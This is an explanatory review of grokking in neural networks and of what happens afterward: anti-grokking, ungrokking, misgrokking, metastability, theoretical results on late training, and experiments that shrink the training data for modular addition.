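# Loss of generalization after grokking, and whether generalizing solutions last

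## Grokking and the ways a network can lose what it learned

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights by small amounts to bring the function's outputs closer to the right answers on a fixed set of examples, the training data. Researchers keep other examples, the test data, out of training. Training accuracy is the share of training examples the network gets right, and test accuracy is the share of test examples it gets right. A network generalizes if its test accuracy is high.

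Training and test accuracy usually rise roughly together. In grokking, test accuracy stays near chance long after training accuracy has reached about 100%, and then climbs sharply. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. In their best-known run, they trained a small transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) to divide modulo 97, using half of all possible equations as training data. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy hardly moved until step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up.

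Most of the research since then concerns the late jump itself. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, point out that much less of it concerns what happens afterwards. A network that has grokked may or may not keep its test accuracy when training continues, when the data change, or when something disturbs the weights. Nearly all the evidence comes from small artificial tasks. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that grokking has no strict definition and that attempts to observe it in realistic training have so far failed. They still think such phenomena are useful for testing general theories of learning, and whether a learned solution lasts is a general enough question to study this way.

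### Addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, which is 17 more than 113, so the answer is 17. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers to add. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. Guessing would be right just under 1% of the time. They trained for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Training accuracy quickly reached 100%, and test accuracy rose to nearly 100% after around 10,000 epochs.

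Two kinds of solution fit the training pairs. A memorizing solution amounts to a list of the 3,830 answers and is useless for any other pair, while a generalizing solution computes the sum. Nanda and colleagues found that their network computes it with trigonometry. The network turns each number into an angle, as a clock face does with hours, combines the sines and cosines of the two angles into those of their sum, and scores every candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)). Here w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, the frequency. The score reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when c is the right answer.

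A single frequency barely separates some wrong answers from the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the right answer totals 5 and the answer that is off by 8 totals only 1.4. The procedure does not depend on which pairs were in the training data, so it works for all 12,769 pairs.

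The trigonometric solution developed gradually before test accuracy jumped. Nanda and colleagues date the memorizing to the first 1,400 epochs. From then until epoch 9,400, the trigonometric solution grew inside the network, but test performance stayed poor because the memorized answers still interfered. Test accuracy jumped between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when the memorized part shrank away. They call the rest of the run "a final stable phase".

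What shrank the memorized part, on their account, was weight decay, a steady pull of all weights towards zero. Its textbook form is a penalty in the training objective:

objective = error on the training data + (λ/2) × (sum of the squared weights)

The number λ sets the strength of the pull. An optimizer is the rule that turns errors into weight changes, and the one in the running example, AdamW, applies the pull directly to the weights. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, every step shrinks each weight by a tenth of a percent, in addition to any change based on the data.

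*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason why this pull should favour the generalizing solution. The usual error measure, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in right answers, but more confidence requires larger weights, which weight decay shrinks. When these two forces balance, the solution that produces more confidence for the same size of weights ends up stronger. A memorizing solution needs larger weights for each further example it stores, whereas the trigonometric one needs weights of the same size however many pairs are in the training data. So there should be a critical dataset size at which the two solutions need equally large weights for the same confidence. Weight decay should favour generalizing when the dataset is larger than this and memorizing when it is smaller.

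Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because the well-known division run by Power and colleagues used none. Nanda and colleagues, however, saw no grokking on modular arithmetic without weight decay or some other form of regularization. Varma and colleagues call their account's reliance on weight decay its biggest limitation. They suspect that the training procedure has an implicit bias toward some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and that this bias works in the same direction as weight decay. They may be right, but this leaves open what keeps a generalizing solution in place when weight decay is zero, and some of the most striking losses of test accuracy come from such runs.

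### Four ways to lose test accuracy

Researchers have coined a separate term for almost every way test accuracy can fall after rising, and the terms are easy to mix up. Looking at what changed before the fall and what stayed fixed helps tell them apart.

In anti-grokking, a network loses generalization as training continues under the same conditions. Hari Prakash and Charles Martin introduced the term in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025). In their later modular-addition experiment, test accuracy averaged 0.97 after grokking and 0.68 at the late checkpoints, with training accuracy at 100% throughout. Ungrokking requires a smaller training set. When Varma and colleagues continued training perfectly generalizing networks on a small part of the data, test accuracy dropped.

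In misgrokking, a network generalizes early in training and later stops generalizing, the reverse of grokking. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, built a two-class task on which a network reached 100% test accuracy early and later fell to nearly 50%, which is chance level. The solution that training favours late suited that task badly. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) makes the general point that regularization keeps steering the network after it has fitted the training data, and that whether this helps depends on how well the properties it favours match the task.

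The mildest case is a temporary dip, in which test accuracy falls and then recovers without intervention. *The Slingshot Mechanism* (Thilak, Littwin and colleagues, 2022) reports one known source, a cycle late in training in which the error spikes and the network briefly gets some of its training examples wrong.

| | Training data | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | What changes before the fall |
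|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-grokking | Same | Stays near 100% | Jumps late, then falls | Only the number of steps |
| Ungrokking | Much smaller part of the original | Stays high on what remains | Falls, to near zero if the cut is deep enough | The data |
| Misgrokking | Same | Stays at 100% | High early, falls late | Which solution the training procedure favours |
| Temporary dips | Same | May dip as well | Falls and recovers | The optimizer goes through an unstable spell |

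The term "misgrokking" specifies a cause, a slow drift towards a solution that fits the training data but suits the task badly. "Anti-grokking" describes only a pair of accuracy curves, so some cases of it could turn out to have the same cause. Anti-grokking is more clearly distinct from ungrokking. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, stress that their networks kept the original data and that their main runs on handwritten digits had no weight decay, which puts those runs outside the theory behind ungrokking.

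A network that has not yet grokked and one that has grokked and then collapsed can both have perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy. Telling them apart requires their accuracies from earlier in training, unless the collapse leaves a trace in the weights.

### What "stable" can mean

A stable attractor is a state that training returns to after a small disturbance and does not leave by itself. A metastable state lasts a long time, but training eventually leaves it. The first is like a marble at the bottom of a deep bowl and the second like a marble in a shallow dent on a shaking table, though the two look the same for a while.

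Much of the noise in training comes from computing each step on a random batch of examples instead of all of them. According to *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the logarithm of the escape time is proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate, so the escape time grows exponentially with that ratio. Ignoring constant factors, if escape takes 10,000 steps with a batch of 100 examples, it takes 100 million with a batch of 200 at the same learning rate.

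In that work, networks escape from the low-accuracy state that precedes grokking. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) likewise treats memorization as the metastable regime and grokking as the escape from it. Neither account settles whether the generalizing solution is an attractor or is also only metastable. Memorization must have looked final for 100,000 steps of the division run, so a generalizing solution that looks final may also be temporary.

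Asking whether a grokked solution is stable can mean three different things, and the answers need not agree.

Whether a solution lasts can mean whether it is a minimum of the training objective, so that no small change to the weights would improve it. The objective does not include the test data, so a minimum may not generalize. In misgrokking, the early solution that generalizes is not a minimum of the full objective, and training only stays near it for a while. Without weight decay, once the network gets every training answer right, larger outputs always reduce cross-entropy a little further, so the weights can grow forever and there is no finite minimum. The only remaining question is then whether the proportions among the weights settle down.

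An optimizer that moves in finite steps may not stay at a true minimum. In a bowl with curvature h, each step of plain gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance from the bottom by (1 − ηh), so the distance shrinks only if h is below 2/η. With a step size of 0.001, that limit is 2,000. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam also divide each step by the recent size of the gradient, plus a tiny constant ε that prevents division by zero. Near a minimum the gradient vanishes, leaving only ε in the denominator, and the effective step size becomes very large. Thilak and colleagues show for a simplified optimizer of this type that convergence is certain only if the curvature is below 2ε/η. With their settings, a step size of 0.001 and ε of 10⁻⁸, the limit is 0.00002, a hundred million times stricter than for plain gradient descent. Adam itself averages over past gradients, so its limit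 is not exactly the same, but it is still stricter than for plain gradient descent.

Noise from random batches adds to the instability. Nanda and colleagues computed every step on their whole training set, which removes that noise. Their network's stability after epoch 14,000 is therefore not evidence that the same solution would be stable with small batches.

The third meaning is whether the solution survives a change in the data or the objective. Ungrokking is an example. If most of the training pairs are removed from the addition task, the trigonometric solution still gets every remaining pair right, but further training replaces it with memorization because memorizing the few pairs left now takes smaller weights. A network can fail this way even after reaching a good minimum for its original data, one that the optimizer would never have left.

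A run that ends soon after grokking does not establish that the network has reached a minimum, because the weights are still moving when test accuracy becomes high. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the sum of squared weights fell sharply during the jump in test accuracy. Such a run is also too short to distinguish an attractor from a metastable state, and because the data stay the same, it doesn't test whether the solution would survive a change in them.

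Common ways of measuring grokking make short runs look sufficient. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) counts a run as grokking when test accuracy first exceeds 0.95 at least 500 epochs after training accuracy reaches 1.0, so a network that later collapsed would still count. Power and colleagues recorded the step at which test accuracy first reached 99% and, for many of their tasks, the best accuracy within a budget of 100,000 steps. Neither figure shows whether accuracy later fell. These measures are reasonable for studying the jump in test accuracy, but they produce little data on what happens afterward. In *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026), 7.6% of the 1,556 measurements came after grokking, about a dozen for each of the ten runs.

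It is hard to know in advance how long to train a network before concluding that its generalization will last. Prakash and Martin's digit network reached its best test accuracy at about a million steps and lost much of that accuracy over the next nine million. In the setting that Lyu and colleagues analyse, the network changes from the early solution to the late one at a time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of weight decay. If weight decay is ten times weaker, a network that will eventually misgrok keeps its perfect test score about ten times as long.

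## Proofs that longer training can destroy generalization

Unlike an experiment, a proof can cover training that never stops, though usually only for a simple network and an idealized optimizer. Several such proofs now exist, and in some of them training reaches a solution that generalizes before settling on a worse one.

### The switch from an early solution to a late one

Lyu and colleagues, who introduced misgrokking, derived it from a theorem about homogeneous networks with large starting weights and a small weight decay λ. In a homogeneous network, multiplying every weight by a number c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c. For example, doubling all the weights in a plain two-layer network without bias terms quadruples every output. The predicted class stays the same, so whether such a network generalizes depends on the proportions among its weights, not on their overall size.

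The theorem also assumes that the output varies smoothly with the weights, that all outputs start at zero, and that training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Time t in gradient flow corresponds to the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The starting weights are a fixed set of values multiplied by a large number A.

At first, weight decay shrinks all the weights at the same rate, so at time t they are close to their starting values times e^(−λt). They are still so large that tiny changes in their proportions change the outputs enough to fit the training data. Over such small changes, the output is very nearly a linear function of the weights, so the network behaves like a linear classifier with fixed features determined by the starting weights. Researchers call this the kernel regime. If these features can separate the training classes,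 gradient flow finds the linear classifier with the largest margin, which is the one whose decision boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example.

This way of fitting the data stops working when A·e^(−λt) has dropped to about 1, which happens at

t = (ln A) / λ

From then on, the network has to change its proportions substantially to keep fitting the data. Weight decay moves it towards the smallest weights that still give every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct class. In a homogeneous network, this amounts to maximizing the margin of the whole network, whose features are free to change. Lyu and colleagues prove that the switch is sharp. If A is large enough, the network is still in the kernel regime at 99% of the switching time and has come close to the second kind of solution by 101%. The same holds for any percentage smaller than 1% on either side,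 again if A is large enough.

With λ = 0.001, the switch happens at about t = 2,300 for A = 10 and t = 4,600 for A = 100. With λ = 0.0001 and A = 100, it happens at about t = 46,000. Increasing the starting weights tenfold thus delays the switch far less than reducing weight decay tenfold.

One of their experiments allows a rough check of the formula. They trained a model to fill in a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries, with A = 10, λ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1. The formula predicts the switch at t = 23,000, or 230,000 steps. The model fitted the training entries in about 10 steps, and its test error dropped sharply after about a million steps. The prediction has the right order of magnitude but is about four times too early, which is not surprising because the formula is exact only for very large A.

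### Why the late solution can be the worse one

The theorem leaves open which of the two solutions generalizes. To find out, Lyu and colleagues turned to a diagonal linear network, a model simple enough that both solutions have a plain description. It has two weights, u and v, for each input x, and its output is

f(x) = (u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂ + …

This is a linear classifier whose effective weights are wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ². Every uᵢ and vᵢ starts at A, so every effective weight starts at zero.

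Early in training, increasing u by a small amount δ and decreasing v by δ changes the effective weight by 4Aδ. This rate is the same for every input, so the smallest movement that fits the data gives the smallest sum of squared effective weights. This solution has the largest L2 margin, which is the margin relative to the square root of that sum.

Late in training, the sum of all the u² and v² matters most because weight decay penalizes it. An effective weight of 0.5 adds the least to this sum, 0.5, when u² is 0.5 and v is 0. The smallest possible sum is therefore the sum of the absolute values of the effective weights, and minimizing it gives the largest L1 margin. The L1 solution concentrates its weight on a few inputs, while the L2 solution spreads it over many because squaring penalizes one large weight more than several small ones.

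An example with two inputs and one training point shows the difference. The point is (2, 1), with label +1, and its score, 2w₁ + w₂, must equal 1. The weights with the smallest sum of squares are w = (0.4, 0.2), which point along (2, 1), while those with the smallest sum of absolute values are w = (0.5, 0), which point along (1, 0).

Suppose the true rule is (2, 1), so that a point's label is the sign of 2x₁ + x₂. The point (1, −3) then has the label −1. The early solution gives it a score of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, which has the correct sign, and the late solution gives it 0.5, which has the wrong sign. Both solutions classify the training point correctly, so training accuracy is 100% throughout. The late solution's direction is 26.6° from the true rule's. If the test points lie evenly in all directions, the late solution misclassifies 26.6/180 of them, or about 15%.

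If the true rule were (1, 0) instead, the same run would count as grokking, because the early solution would be wrong on 15% of the test points and the late one on none.

For a single training point, gradient flow with the exponential error measure from the classification theorem has an exact solution. The ratio w₁/w₂ equals 2·cosh(4R), where R is the training error accumulated so far. The ratio stays near 2, the direction of the early solution, while R is close to zero, then rises without limit as R grows. With A = 100 and λ = 0.001, the ratio is 2.02 at t = 3,600, 2.4 at 4,600, 5.5 at 5,600 and 15 at 6,600. The point (1, −3) becomes misclassified when the ratio passes 3, at about t = 4,900.

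In this example, the late solution is a stable attractor but the early one, which generalizes perfectly, is not, so a test of stability alone would favour the wrong solution.

Lyu and colleagues produced both outcomes in experiments with diagonal networks. For grokking, they used a weight decay of 0.001 and 256 training examples, each with 100,000 inputs, only three of which affected the label. Ignoring constant factors, standard bounds put the number of examples needed at 3 × 100,000 = 300,000 for the early L2 solution and 3² × ln(100,000), or about 104, for the late L1 solution. So 256 examples should be far too few for the L2 solution but may be enough for the L1 solution. The network quickly fitted the training set but failed on the test set, and its test accuracy rose to 100% after the switch to the L1 solution.

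The misgrokking run, in which test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly 50%, used 32 training examples and a true rule in a random direction, which depends a little on every input. An empty gap 25 units wide separated the two classes along that direction, while the random spread of the data had a standard deviation of 1. The early solution generalized because it could add up small contributions from all the inputs. After the switch, the network relied on a few inputs, each with only a small part of the gap.

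The second dataset is contrived, since few real tasks have classes so far apart. The experiment shows that misgrokking is possible, but not that it is common. For modular addition, the late solution seems to be the one that generalizes. Lyu and colleagues trained a two-layer network on addition modulo 97 with weight decay, and its test accuracy jumped to 100% late in training. Larger starting weights or weaker weight decay only delayed the jump. Their mechanism therefore gives no reason to expect test accuracy to fall later on that task.

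For late training, the theorem guarantees only that the weights come close to a point that meets the first-order (KKT) conditions for a maximum margin, and some points that are not optimal also meet them. In the two-input example, the direction (0, 1) does, although it needs a sum of squared weights twice as large as the optimal direction needs. The theorem places this approach at some moment shortly after the switch and doesn't cover what happens later.

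### Logistic regression that ends in overfitting

Misgrokking needs weight decay and large starting weights. Logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy, can end in a poor solution without either.

*Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2024) examines two classes that lie at opposite ends of one axis, with random noise in d other directions. A classifier that uses only that axis gets every example right, including unseen ones. The paper examines when gradient descent on N training examples ends up with this classifier.

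If some combination of the noisy directions alone separates the two classes of training examples, the model ends in an overfitting solution. Otherwise, it ends at the generalizing one. When the number of training examples N and the number of noisy directions d are both large, such a combination almost certainly exists for d/N above 1/2 and almost certainly doesn't below it. With 1,000 training examples, the threshold is about 500 noisy directions.

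The reason is again a preference for large margins. When a linear classifier can separate the data, the weights keep growing and their direction approaches the one with the largest L2 margin. The smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 point in this same direction. In units where the generalizing solution needs weights of squared size 1, if the noise separates the training set with margin M, the best mixture of the first axis and the noise has squared size 1/(1 + M²). This is below 1 for any positive M, so the weights approach the direction of the mixture instead of the generalizing solution, even when the noise barely separates the classes.

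How much accuracy this costs depends on M. Beck and colleagues show that the final test accuracy is

½ · [1 + erf(1 / (σM√2))]

where σ is the strength of the noise relative to the distance of each class from the centre, and erf is the error function from statistics. For σM = 1 the formula gives 84%, and for σM = 2 it gives 69%. Just above the threshold M is close to zero and accuracy is still nearly perfect, so the damage grows gradually as d/N rises.

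This theorem describes where training ends. Test accuracy need not have been higher earlier, so a model above the threshold may never have generalized. Slightly below the threshold, the overfitting solution is only weakly unstable, so training can stay close to it for a very long time before moving to the generalizing solution, which is how grokking arises in this model.

Generalization does fall if the training set shrinks. With 400 noisy directions, the ratio of directions to examples is 0.4 for 1,000 examples and 0.57 for 700. On a given training set, gradient descent approaches the same direction wherever it starts, so a model that generalized on 1,000 examples would drift towards overfitting if training continued on 700 of them. Varma and colleagues' account of ungrokking also has a threshold in the number of examples, but their threshold comes from weight decay, which this model doesn't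 have.

The labels in this model contain no errors. In *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) instead consider partly random labels, as the standard logistic model assumes. They prove that the test cross-entropy approaches the best possible value if training stops early, but goes to infinity if training continues to convergence.

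Test cross-entropy can become infinite while accuracy barely changes. As the weights grow without limit, so does the model's confidence, and a small share of confident mistakes is enough to make the cross-entropy infinite. The second result concerns accuracy. A model that fits every training label can need exponentially many examples to get close to the best possible accuracy, while polynomially many are enough with early stopping. This lower bound applies to every method that fits all the labels, so it would still hold if late training favored a different solution that fits them.

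### Newer results on where training ends

*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) covers training beyond the point where Lyu and colleagues' theorem stops. Its proof applies to gradient flow with very small weight decay on a broad class of smooth objectives, mainly regression problems, where the network predicts a number. The proof does not require large starting weights.

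Training again has two phases. In the first, the network behaves as if there were no weight decay and reaches a solution that fits the data. Such solutions usually form a connected surface. In the second phase, which starts at a time of about 1/λ, the network drifts along this surface in the direction that shrinks its weights fastest. If the drift leads to a point where the weights are strictly smaller than at all neighbouring solutions, and λ is small enough, the network stays close to that point forever.

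This result comes close to proving that a grokked solution can last. In one of the paper's experiments, a model had to reconstruct a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 (built from only three independent patterns) from half of its entries, with λ = 0.001. By about t = 1, the model fitted the known entries but had large errors on the rest. By about t = 10,000, it had moved to the true matrix. If the true matrix is a strict minimum of the weight size in the sense of the theorem, longer training should keep the model there.

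Boursier and colleagues make no assumption about the test data, and they point out that their result does not by itself imply any improvement in test error. The drift can also increase test error. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂, but x₂ is zero in every training example. A linear model that starts with a weight of 1 on x₂ predicts almost perfectly once it learns the weight on x₁. Weight decay then shrinks the weight on x₂ as e^(−λt), because nothing in the training data counteracts the decay. With λ = 0.001, that weight has halved by t = 693, which worsens predictions when x₂ is nonzero but does not affect training error.

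Other work finds that networks can lose generalization in the opposite direction, learning useful features first and ending as something like a kernel classifier. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) analysed two-layer networks with m hidden neurons, trained without weight decay on noisy data. The correct answer depended on a single direction in the input space.

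When the output weights start small, the neurons align with this direction within a time that does not depend on m, and training and test error fall together. At times of order m, the output weights grow large enough for the network to fit the noise. The alignment then shrinks to about 1/√m, and test error rises to the level of a method with fixed features. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning. The best time to stop training is at the end of the first phase. If the amount of data grows in proportion to network size, larger networks start to overfit later.

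Most of this analysis applies dynamical mean field theory, a method from statistical physics, to an approximate version of the network. Its predictions agree well with simulations of real two-layer networks, but only a small part of the analysis is rigorous. Montanari and Urbani prove that the gap between training and test error stays small for times well below m^(1/4), where m is the number of neurons. For 10,000 neurons, ignoring constants, that bound is a time of 10, whereas they expect overfitting at around 10,000. Their prediction that the network eventually loses generalization depends on the approximation and is not proved.

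A network can also lose its features without a rise in test error. Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026), in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, studied infinitely wide two-layer networks that train on fresh examples at every step, so they cannot overfit a fixed training set. They give conditions under which the alignment R grows and then falls to zero while the output weights a grow without limit. The conditions involve the initial size of the output weights and a mismatch between the nonlinear parts of the network and of the true rule.

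The product a·R approaches a constant, so the network keeps the linear part of the true rule exactly right. The quadratic and higher parts depend on a·R², a·R³ and so on, which vanish, so the network becomes a linear predictor. Its test error still falls throughout, because the early aligned network was not accurate either. The unlearning is slow: in two simulated cases, R fell in proportion to t^(−1/3) and t^(−1/4), so training time had to grow 8-fold or 16-fold for R to halve. The result assumes that the first layer adapts much faster than the second. Imai and colleagues support this assumption with simulations but prove it only for small R.

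Both studies describe a loss of features, but the network gets worse at its task only in Montanari and Urbani's study. A network may still be improving after its internal features have faded, so evidence of lost generalization has to include test performance.

### What the proofs leave out

None of these proofs covers Adam or its variant AdamW, which Nanda and colleagues used for modular addition. Adam rescales the gradient of each weight separately, so late in training it may favour different solutions than gradient descent does. It also changes the timing, as Beck and colleagues needed strong noise to get pronounced grokking with gradient descent but saw it with Adam at a noise level of σ = 1.

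The results for neural networks also describe training as a continuous flow. Imai and colleagues start from discrete steps, but these become a flow when the network is infinitely wide. Gradient flow never increases a fixed objective, so it cannot produce the error spikes that Thilak and colleagues observed.

The proofs also mostly leave out deep networks. Lyu and colleagues' theorem allows any number of layers, but only if the network is smooth and homogeneous. This excludes networks with the common ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero, and standard transformers, whose attention layers are not homogeneous. Lyu and colleagues work out what the late solution computes only for diagonal networks and matrix completion, and the other proofs about specific models cover only linear models or two-layer networks.

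Zero weight decay is the most important case for anti-grokking. Homogeneous classifiers still drift towards a larger margin without it, but extremely slowly. When Lyu and colleagues removed weight decay from their modular addition run, test accuracy rose from about 0% at t = 10^100 to 100% at t = 10^10,000. They could reach such times only by dividing the learning rate by the training error, which made the steps enormous as the error vanished. No run with a constant learning rate would reach them. If anti-grokking without weight decay comes from the same kind of drift, something in ordinary training must speed it up enormously. An adaptive optimizer could do that, since its effective steps also grow as gradients vanish, but nobody has proved that it does.

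## Experiments that shrink the training data

Varma and colleagues predicted ungrokking from their explanation of grokking before they observed it. In that explanation, memorizing takes smaller weights than generalizing when the dataset is below a critical size, so weight decay should push even a grokked network back to memorizing.

### Circuit efficiency and the critical dataset size

In this work, a circuit is any mechanism inside the network that turns an input into scores (logits) for the possible answers. One circuit is more efficient than another if it produces equally high scores for the right answers with smaller weights. A memorizing circuit should become less efficient as the dataset grows, but a generalizing circuit should not, because it already gets new examples right.

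Varma and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two circuits that both fit the training data. Training adjusts only their strengths, g for the generalizing circuit and m for the memorizing one, to minimize

objective = cross-entropy(g + m) + (λ/2) × [(G·g^(1/κ))² + (M·m^(1/κ))²]

G and M are the sizes of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) that each circuit needs at strength 1, and λ is the strength of weight decay. The number κ describes how fast a circuit's scores grow with its weights, so that doubling all the weights multiplies the scores by 2^κ.

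Both circuits give the same scores on the training data, so the cross-entropy depends only on the total g + m. Weight decay alone determines how this total divides between them. For κ below 2, the best division is

g/m = (M/G)^(2κ/(2−κ))

In their simulations κ is 1.2, which makes the exponent 3. Suppose that G is always 1 and that M² grows in proportion to the number of examples, reaching 1 at 1,000 examples. The second assumption is only for illustration, but it makes the crossing easy to see:

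| Training examples | Weights for memorizing (M) | Weights for generalizing (G) | Generalizing : memorizing strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 : 8 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 : 1 |
| 4,000 | 2 | 1 | 8 : 1 |

In this model, the critical dataset size is 1,000 examples. On a test input, the memorizing circuit gives its high score to a wrong answer, so the network is right only if the generalizing circuit is stronger. Test accuracy therefore jumps at 1,000 examples, although the circuits' strengths change smoothly.

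The formula for g/m does not contain λ, so the strength of weight decay should not affect the critical size or the final test accuracy, although some weight decay has to be present.

### Measuring the two circuits separately

Varma and colleagues tested these predictions by training one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They used AdamW and computed each step on the whole training set.

To measure efficiency, the researchers needed networks that contained only one kind of circuit. For memorizing networks, they trained on random answers, which leave no rule to find. For generalizing networks, they used large training sets and checked that over 95% of the logit norm, the overall size of the scores, lay in the trigonometric subspace. This subspace contains every pattern of scores that is a weighted sum of the terms cos(w(a + b − c)) for the 56 possible frequencies w. A network produces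 113 scores for each of 12,769 pairs, about 1.4 million in total, so one that didn't use the trigonometric method would be very unlikely to pass this check.

The memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same score on more examples, while the generalizing networks needed weights of about the same size at every dataset size. Both results match the prediction, but they varied widely between random seeds (different random starting weights), and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than some of the generalizing ones. Varma and colleagues suspect that a generalizing circuit's efficiency depends on which frequencies it uses.

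Random answers may also make memorizing look less efficient than it is. In real addition a + b equals b + a, so a network could store one answer for both orders. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) gave both orders the same random answer for this reason when they measured how much a network can memorize in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*. More efficient memorizing would raise the critical dataset size, but generalizing would still be more efficient above that size.

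### Ungrokking

For the ungrokking experiment, Varma and colleagues first trained networks on all 12,769 pairs. They then continued training on a subset and measured accuracy on the remaining pairs. They used seven subset sizes from 390 to 1,494 pairs, or 3% to 12% of the total, with ten seeds per size.

Training accuracy stayed at 100% throughout. On the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell from 100% to nearly zero. On intermediate subsets, it settled in between, such as at about 70% in some runs with 800 to 1,000 pairs. The curves of final test accuracy against subset size were almost the same for different strengths of weight decay.

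Nine other tasks, from modular arithmetic and permutation composition, gave similar results. Test accuracy fell in many cases, often to nearly zero, and for most tasks the threshold was the same at every strength of weight decay. These runs stopped after 100,000 steps on the subset, so some networks that kept their accuracy might have lost it later.

Weight decay can still be too strong or too weak for a network to generalize. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports experiments on addition modulo 10 with a network of about 12,000 parameters. The share of runs that grokked was 20% without weight decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and zero at 1.0, where the best test accuracy averaged 2%. These results don't conflict with Varma and colleagues' prediction, because it concerns where training ends once a network can fit its data.

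They describe ungrokking as a special case of catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while it learns something new. Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, report an ordinary case of catastrophic forgetting. They trained a network that had grokked addition modulo 113 on addition modulo 107, and it quickly learned the new task and forgot the old one. The two tasks conflict, since 60 + 70 is 17 modulo 113 but 23 modulo 107.

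In ungrokking, every remaining pair keeps its old answer, so the smaller training set doesn't contradict the original one. Catastrophic forgetting in general also gives no reason to expect a sharp threshold in the number of remaining examples, or to expect that threshold to be the same for different strengths of weight decay. The efficiency argument predicts both, and these more specific predictions are the best evidence for it.

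The test accuracy is unusual because the networks had trained on the left-out pairs before the cut. However, they had been computing the answers with the trigonometric circuit, so they lost a general rule and not just a list of memorized answers.

### Semi-grokking

Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, so training could favour one of them completely or keep a mixture of both. A mixture should produce semi-grokking, a late rise to middling test accuracy. The theory therefore allows semi-grokking but does not firmly predict it.

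Semi-grokking, in which a network generalizes late and only partly, is hard to find. Power and colleagues had reported that smaller datasets need more training before a network generalizes, and near the critical size the delay becomes very long. The critical size also differs between seeds, and a small change in the balance between the memorizing and generalizing circuits changes test accuracy a lot. Varma and colleagues therefore trained 200 networks from scratch, with ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples.

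At least 6 of the 200 runs ended in clear semi-grokking, including one with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalized fully. In one run with 1,532 examples, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs, stayed there for 10 million more, and then rose to 100% as the weights suddenly shrank. Varma and colleagues suggest that the network had developed a more efficient generalizing circuit that takes longer to learn.

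Varma and colleagues expect that many of the semi-grokked networks would also have generalized fully with more training. If so, some of the six cases are long pauses rather than final states. Test accuracy in semi-grokking can also spike several times before it settles, and they do not explain why.

The ungrokking runs are better evidence that a mixture can last, because they reach their final state much faster. Across these runs, the strength of the trigonometric part relative to the memorizing part changed steadily with subset size, over six orders of magnitude. This measure tends to overestimate the trigonometric part, but a complete switch from one circuit to the other would not produce such a steady change.

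Mixtures are somewhat hard to reconcile with the two-circuit model. If κ is 2 or more, the model predicts that the more efficient circuit gets all the strength. In a plain network κ equals the number of layers, and a transformer also multiplies several weight matrices together, so taken literally, the model would rule out mixtures. The discrepancy probably comes from the simplifying assumption that both circuits give identical scores on every training example. Real circuits probably don't, so each can reduce errors that the other leaves.

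Huang and colleagues studied how the threshold depends on network size. They trained transformers of seven widths on 2,000 to 4,000 examples of addition modulo 113, with 11 seeds per setting. Wider networks needed less data: a width of 64 gave nearly perfect test accuracy with 3,000 examples, while a width of 32 needed 4,000. They also report semi-grokking over a range of about 1,000 examples for every width. That range comes from accuracies averaged over seeds, however, and an average of 50% can also mean that half the networks generalized and half failed. (They also use "ungrokking" for networks that never generalize, which is a different phenomenon.)

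### The threshold depends on where training starts

In Varma and colleagues' experiments, no single critical dataset size applied to both new and grokked networks. A network trained from scratch reached a test accuracy of about 70% with around 2,000 examples, whereas grokked networks still had about 70% after their training data was cut to 800–1,000. Varma and colleagues call the critical size "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

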